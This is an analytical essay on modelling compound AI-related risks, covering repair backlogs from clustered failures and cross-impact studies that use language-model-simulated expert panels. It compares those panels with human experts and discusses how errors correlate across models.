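Every input to this growth model is a catastrophe, so it can't show whether moderate failures add up to a disaster. The same programme, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, advertised a role-playing exercise with this limitation. In *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, runaway AI, a pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash arrive within days of one another. Undheim's survey and literature review supported the idea that "even mid-range risks may become systemic", but the model doesn't test it.

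Its scale is also too coarse to register them. Even a low effect, at its full 10%, would leave the world economy 8% smaller after 25 years. AI-assisted fraud that cost a country 0.1% of its output for one year would round to zero.

Small failures can also interact by arriving close together, because repairs fall behind. Suppose a country can repair four units of damage a year, and each AI failure does one unit. If four failures arrive three months apart, the country repairs each one before the next begins, and unrepaired damage averages half a unit over the year. If all four arrive in January, the backlog takes all year to clear, and the average is two units. Total damage for the year is the same in both cases, so a model with yearly time steps doesn't capture the difference.

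With five failures a year, the backlog grows by one unit a year and reaches ten units after ten years, although no single failure is worse than before. The fifth failure each year does more lasting harm than the other four together. This interaction comes from the limit on repairs, not from a multiplier entered into the model.

Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic growth dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, reached a similar conclusion about natural disasters. They found that averaging short shocks over the yearly steps of a long-term growth model can make the damage look too small. In their own model, which doesn't assume the economy is always in balance, the eventual cost of extreme events was 20 times the direct cost. Repeated disasters could also trap an economy, which may partly explain why some poor countries that often suffer them fail to develop.

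Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge other limits. They couldn't model all the relevant interactions, measured every force only by its effect on economic growth and decline, and didn't follow any chain of events from one area of society to the next. They suggest that later studies use 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many indicators, and expect the results to be far worse. More indicators would help only if researchers knew how they affect one another, and the number of pairs to assess would rise from 171 with the current 19 indicators to about 180 million with 19,000.

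Institutions with far better data also have trouble analyzing compound shocks. *Financial climate risk* (2024) cites a July 2023 survey of the NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors. About 60% of respondents regularly considered compound shocks in their general stress tests, but only 25% had included them in their climate scenarios. Respondents lacked data, methods and models for combined effects that exceed the sum of the separate effects.

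Unlike catastrophes, moderate AI failures happen often enough to measure. Researchers could record how long each outage, fraud wave or batch of software flaws takes to clear up, and whether it takes longer when several arrive together. The PHP Foundation would be a good place to start, because its bug reports have increased while its number of contributors has stayed the same. If repairs slow down as failures accumulate, the size of the slowdown could replace the multiplier that Undheim and Ahmad had to choose.

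## Language models in place of the expert panel

Undheim and Ahmad applied one rule to every combination of catastrophes, so they needed no panel to judge the interactions. A panel's work grows quickly with the size of the matrix. Each of ten descriptors with three states can influence nine others, and each influence needs a score for every pair of states, which makes

10 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 810 scores.

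At the climate experts' pace of about half a minute per score, that would take nearly seven hours. Fifteen descriptors need 1,890 scores, which would take almost 16 hours. Researchers who use human experts therefore keep the matrix small or divide it among specialists, and they rarely ask anyone to fill it in twice.

### One model in five roles

In March 2026, Andrew Ross of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and Alan Ross of Google used a language model in place of an entire expert panel. Their *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses cross-impact balance (CIB) to explore Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) had already replaced expert commentary with text from language models, but Ross and Ross know of no earlier CIB study with an AI panel.

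A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote the parts of all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors, such as public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy, and gave each one three states. It then filled in the 1,890 scores and gave each a confidence code from 1 to 5.

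The experts were instructed to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. Each had to state a position with reasons, and any dissent was recorded in the transcript, but the panel then had to settle on one score. Only that score and its confidence code entered the matrix. If three experts favoured +2 and two favoured −2, a compromise of +1 would match nobody's view. The climate researchers avoided this problem by keeping their two panels' matrices separate.

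The confidence codes partly serve the same purpose. The program ran the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing new scores around the agreed values. Scores with a confidence code of 5 typically deviate by 0.2 points, and those with a code of 1 by 1.5 points. But the same model supplied both the scores and the codes, so a wrong score with a high confidence code hardly varies between runs.

The panel also agreed on a rule that involves three descriptors. Fast permitting promotes a strong electricity grid, and this effect grows by one point if public acceptance is high. The panel proposed this rule because one stage of the workshop required rules of this kind. In the worked example, frequent attacks and low trust were each harmless alone. A similar rule could represent their combined effect without an extra descriptor.

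Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with human judgements. They published the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words and include two later workshops. In one workshop, ten simulated stakeholders chose a single path for energy modellers to use. The instructions favoured paths that reach net zero by 2050, and an earlier screening had removed paths that improved and then slipped back. A search for dangerous combinations would have to start with the rejected paths.

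### From end states to paths

Ross and Ross moved the system through six dates, from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, whereas standard CIB lists end states without dates. At each date, a few descriptors, including public acceptance, could change by chance, with probabilities the panel had set. The program then applied the CIB rule to the other descriptors and used the result as the starting point for the next date. Each run produces a path, and the 10,000 runs show how often each state occurs at each date.

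Carrying each period's result into the next matters for moderate failures, because a wave of fraud that ends by 2030 may leave behind low trust that makes the next wave worse. Zhao's chain of scenarios doesn't do this, because the choice for each period is independent of the period before. Zhao wanted to spare experts an older technique that requires them to build a new matrix whenever a descriptor crosses a threshold, without knowing in advance how often that will happen. Filling in every period's matrix at the start avoids this, but it would take 11,340 scores for the German study.

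Ross and Ross used the same average scores for all six dates and increased only the uncertainty around them, which was 50% larger by 2050. A panel simulated by a language model could produce a new matrix for each date and still carry the state of the system forward, though nobody has shown that a model's scores for 2050 would be useful.

### A shock in 2030

Once a path has dates, an analyst can disturb the system briefly and see whether it recovers. In the four-descriptor example with the heavier push from an overloaded government, the system would recover from a brief burst of attacks, but a shock that also lowered trust would leave it in the all-bad state after the shock ended.

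Ross tested brief shocks on the German matrix in April 2026. His shock did not push a chosen descriptor into a bad state. It added random errors to the scores, as every run did in every period, but made them 4.5 times as large as usual in 2030. For comparison, he ran three other sets of simulations, with 500 runs in each ensemble:

| Simulations | What changes | Paths with high emissions |
|---|---|---|
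| Shock | larger random errors in 2030 only | at or near zero |
| Alternative worlds | three versions of the matrix, one of them hostile to the transition | at or near zero |
| Uncertain scores | a new draw of every score at each date, plus random disturbances | 2.8% at the end |
| Ordinary disturbances | random disturbances of the usual size | at or near zero |

The system almost never settled in a high-emissions future after the shock. This is weak evidence of resilience, because a large share of all starting states lead to the matrix's one dominant resting point, which has net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. A shock can move the system to a different resting point only if the matrix contains one.

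In the runs with the 2030 shock, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario, and the gaps added up to an average of 16.5 points per path. With six periods per path, that is about 2.6 inconsistent periods, each out of balance by about 6.4 points on average. The shock caused only part of this. Ross capped the calculation at seven moves per period, one descriptor at a time, because otherwise most periods would have ended in the same scenario. All 15 descriptors started in their middle state, and if every one had to move, a path would spend at least two periods out of balance even without a shock. Ross gives no matching figure for the runs without the shock, so the shock's contribution is unknown.

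The 2.8% is 14 runs out of 500, and it depends heavily on another setting, the growth of uncertainty. The simulated panel had agreed that uncertainty should grow by half by 2050, but Ross made it grow sixfold for these runs. A score with the lowest confidence would then have a typical deviation of 9 points on a scale that runs only from −3 to +3. If the agreed score was 0, about three-quarters of the draws would land on one of the two extremes. Ross describes the 2.8% as rare within this set of simulations, not as a validated probability, and says many of the settings are illustrative.

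Andrew Ross's *PyCIB* (2025), the free software behind both studies, also shows which influences keep a descriptor in its state in a given scenario and suggests changes that would shift it. An analyst could use this to find the few scores on which a collapse of public trust depends, and ask human experts about only those. A separate module fits probabilities to ratios, as Salo and Roponen do, but according to the documentation, these probabilities don't come from the CIB scores.

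### Comparisons with human panels

The closest test of a model against human scores in CIB is still Claude's attempt at the Polycrisis Core Model, in which 40% of the scores were identical. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) tested GPT-5 on a related method, Frederic Vester's sensitivity model, which also uses a matrix of influences. It sorts factors into four roles, such as levers, which strongly affect other factors but are little affected themselves. The human reference was a Swedish study of clothing shipments from China to the Nordic countries. Pehlke and Jansen gave GPT-5 a short description of the same problem and ran it 100 times.

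On average, the model identified 55.5% of the 26 factors in the Swedish study. Single runs ranged from 23% to 81%, so one run is a poor guide to what the model can produce. The model nearly always found fuel prices but did much worse on factors internal to the company, where the match rate was 39%. A study of AI failures might have the same gap, since few texts describe how many people at a ministry could respond to an attack. Where the factors matched, the model gave them the same role 57% of the time. Pehlke and Jansen think that human workshops would vary too, which is plausible, but they had only one human study and couldn't measure that variation. They also had another GPT-5 model grade the analyses. It gave the human study 93 out of 100 and the simulated ones an average of 92.97, which may show mainly that GPT-5 recognises a well-formed report.

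*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) had better human data. It compared panels of five simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with three published expert studies. One study had asked how likely an attacker is to succeed in developing malware with help from AI of a given ability, which is the kind of conditional probability that fills a cross-impact matrix. On average, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5 percentage points and Claude's differed from the same panel by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

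The models agreed less with the human experts about distant dates. Both models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. Cross-impact studies usually look at least that far ahead. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models also rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than human experts did. Neither result proves the models wrong, but a panel that underrates risks is poorly suited to finding disasters.

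A ransomware question in the second study shows how a shared mistake can arise. The briefing listed the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay when they do, $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts on each of the two models started from the product of both figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz traced the error through the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median. Without human answers for comparison, agreement among eight out of ten experts from two companies' models would have looked like a solid consensus.

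### How many judges a simulated panel is worth

Shared errors don't cancel when an analyst averages many judgements. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. It averaged 0.77, and Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

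| Judges | Worth, if *r* = 0.2 | Worth, if *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

On these figures, five human experts would be worth more than a thousand models. But 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two perfect forecasters give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, both are off by half in the same direction every time, so their errors correlate perfectly although neither has made a mistake. A fair comparison would need human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions.

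Tests with definite right answers avoid this problem and also reveal shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Mixing models from different companies seems the obvious remedy, and Ross and Ross mention it as an option. It should do more than varying the personas. Lorenz and Fritz found that, before discussion, different personas on one model gave answers 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After discussion, the first gap was 0.5 points and the second was 4.4. Five experts simulated by one model are therefore likely to end up nearly unanimous, even if they are told to argue.

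Mixing models from different families reduces their shared errors only slightly, if at all. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With another way of reading the models' internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs within a family. An example shows why the gain is small. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, both would accept 9% of them if their errors were independent, 16.6% if the correlation were 0.36, and 14.5% if it were 0.26. More accurate models would accept fewer false claims, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are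 also more alike.

### What cheap repetition can test

Running one model's matrix ten thousand times shows how the results respond to changes in the scores, but not whether the scores are right. A narrow band around a result may reflect only the number of runs.

Repetition is better suited to looking for omissions, such as a pair of failures that are harmful only in combination. Finding them means asking, for each score, whether some other state would change it. For each of the 1,890 scores in the German matrix, there are 13 other descriptors with three states each, which makes 73,710 questions. At half a minute each, they would take a person about 15 working weeks. A model could answer all of them, and human experts could check the few hundred most alarming answers. The model could still miss a dangerous combination, but the experts would see candidates that they would not otherwise have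 had time to consider.

Another easy check is to ask about the same influence in opposite words. If a model's answers accept both that frequent attacks strengthen trust in officials and that they weaken it, the answers contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims this way and exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

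Past events are a poor test of simulated panels because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as likely leaks. The German study can at least be checked soon, because in all of Ross's simulations the share of paths aligned with net zero rises sharply in 2030, although the simulated panel rated Germany's 2030 targets as at risk.
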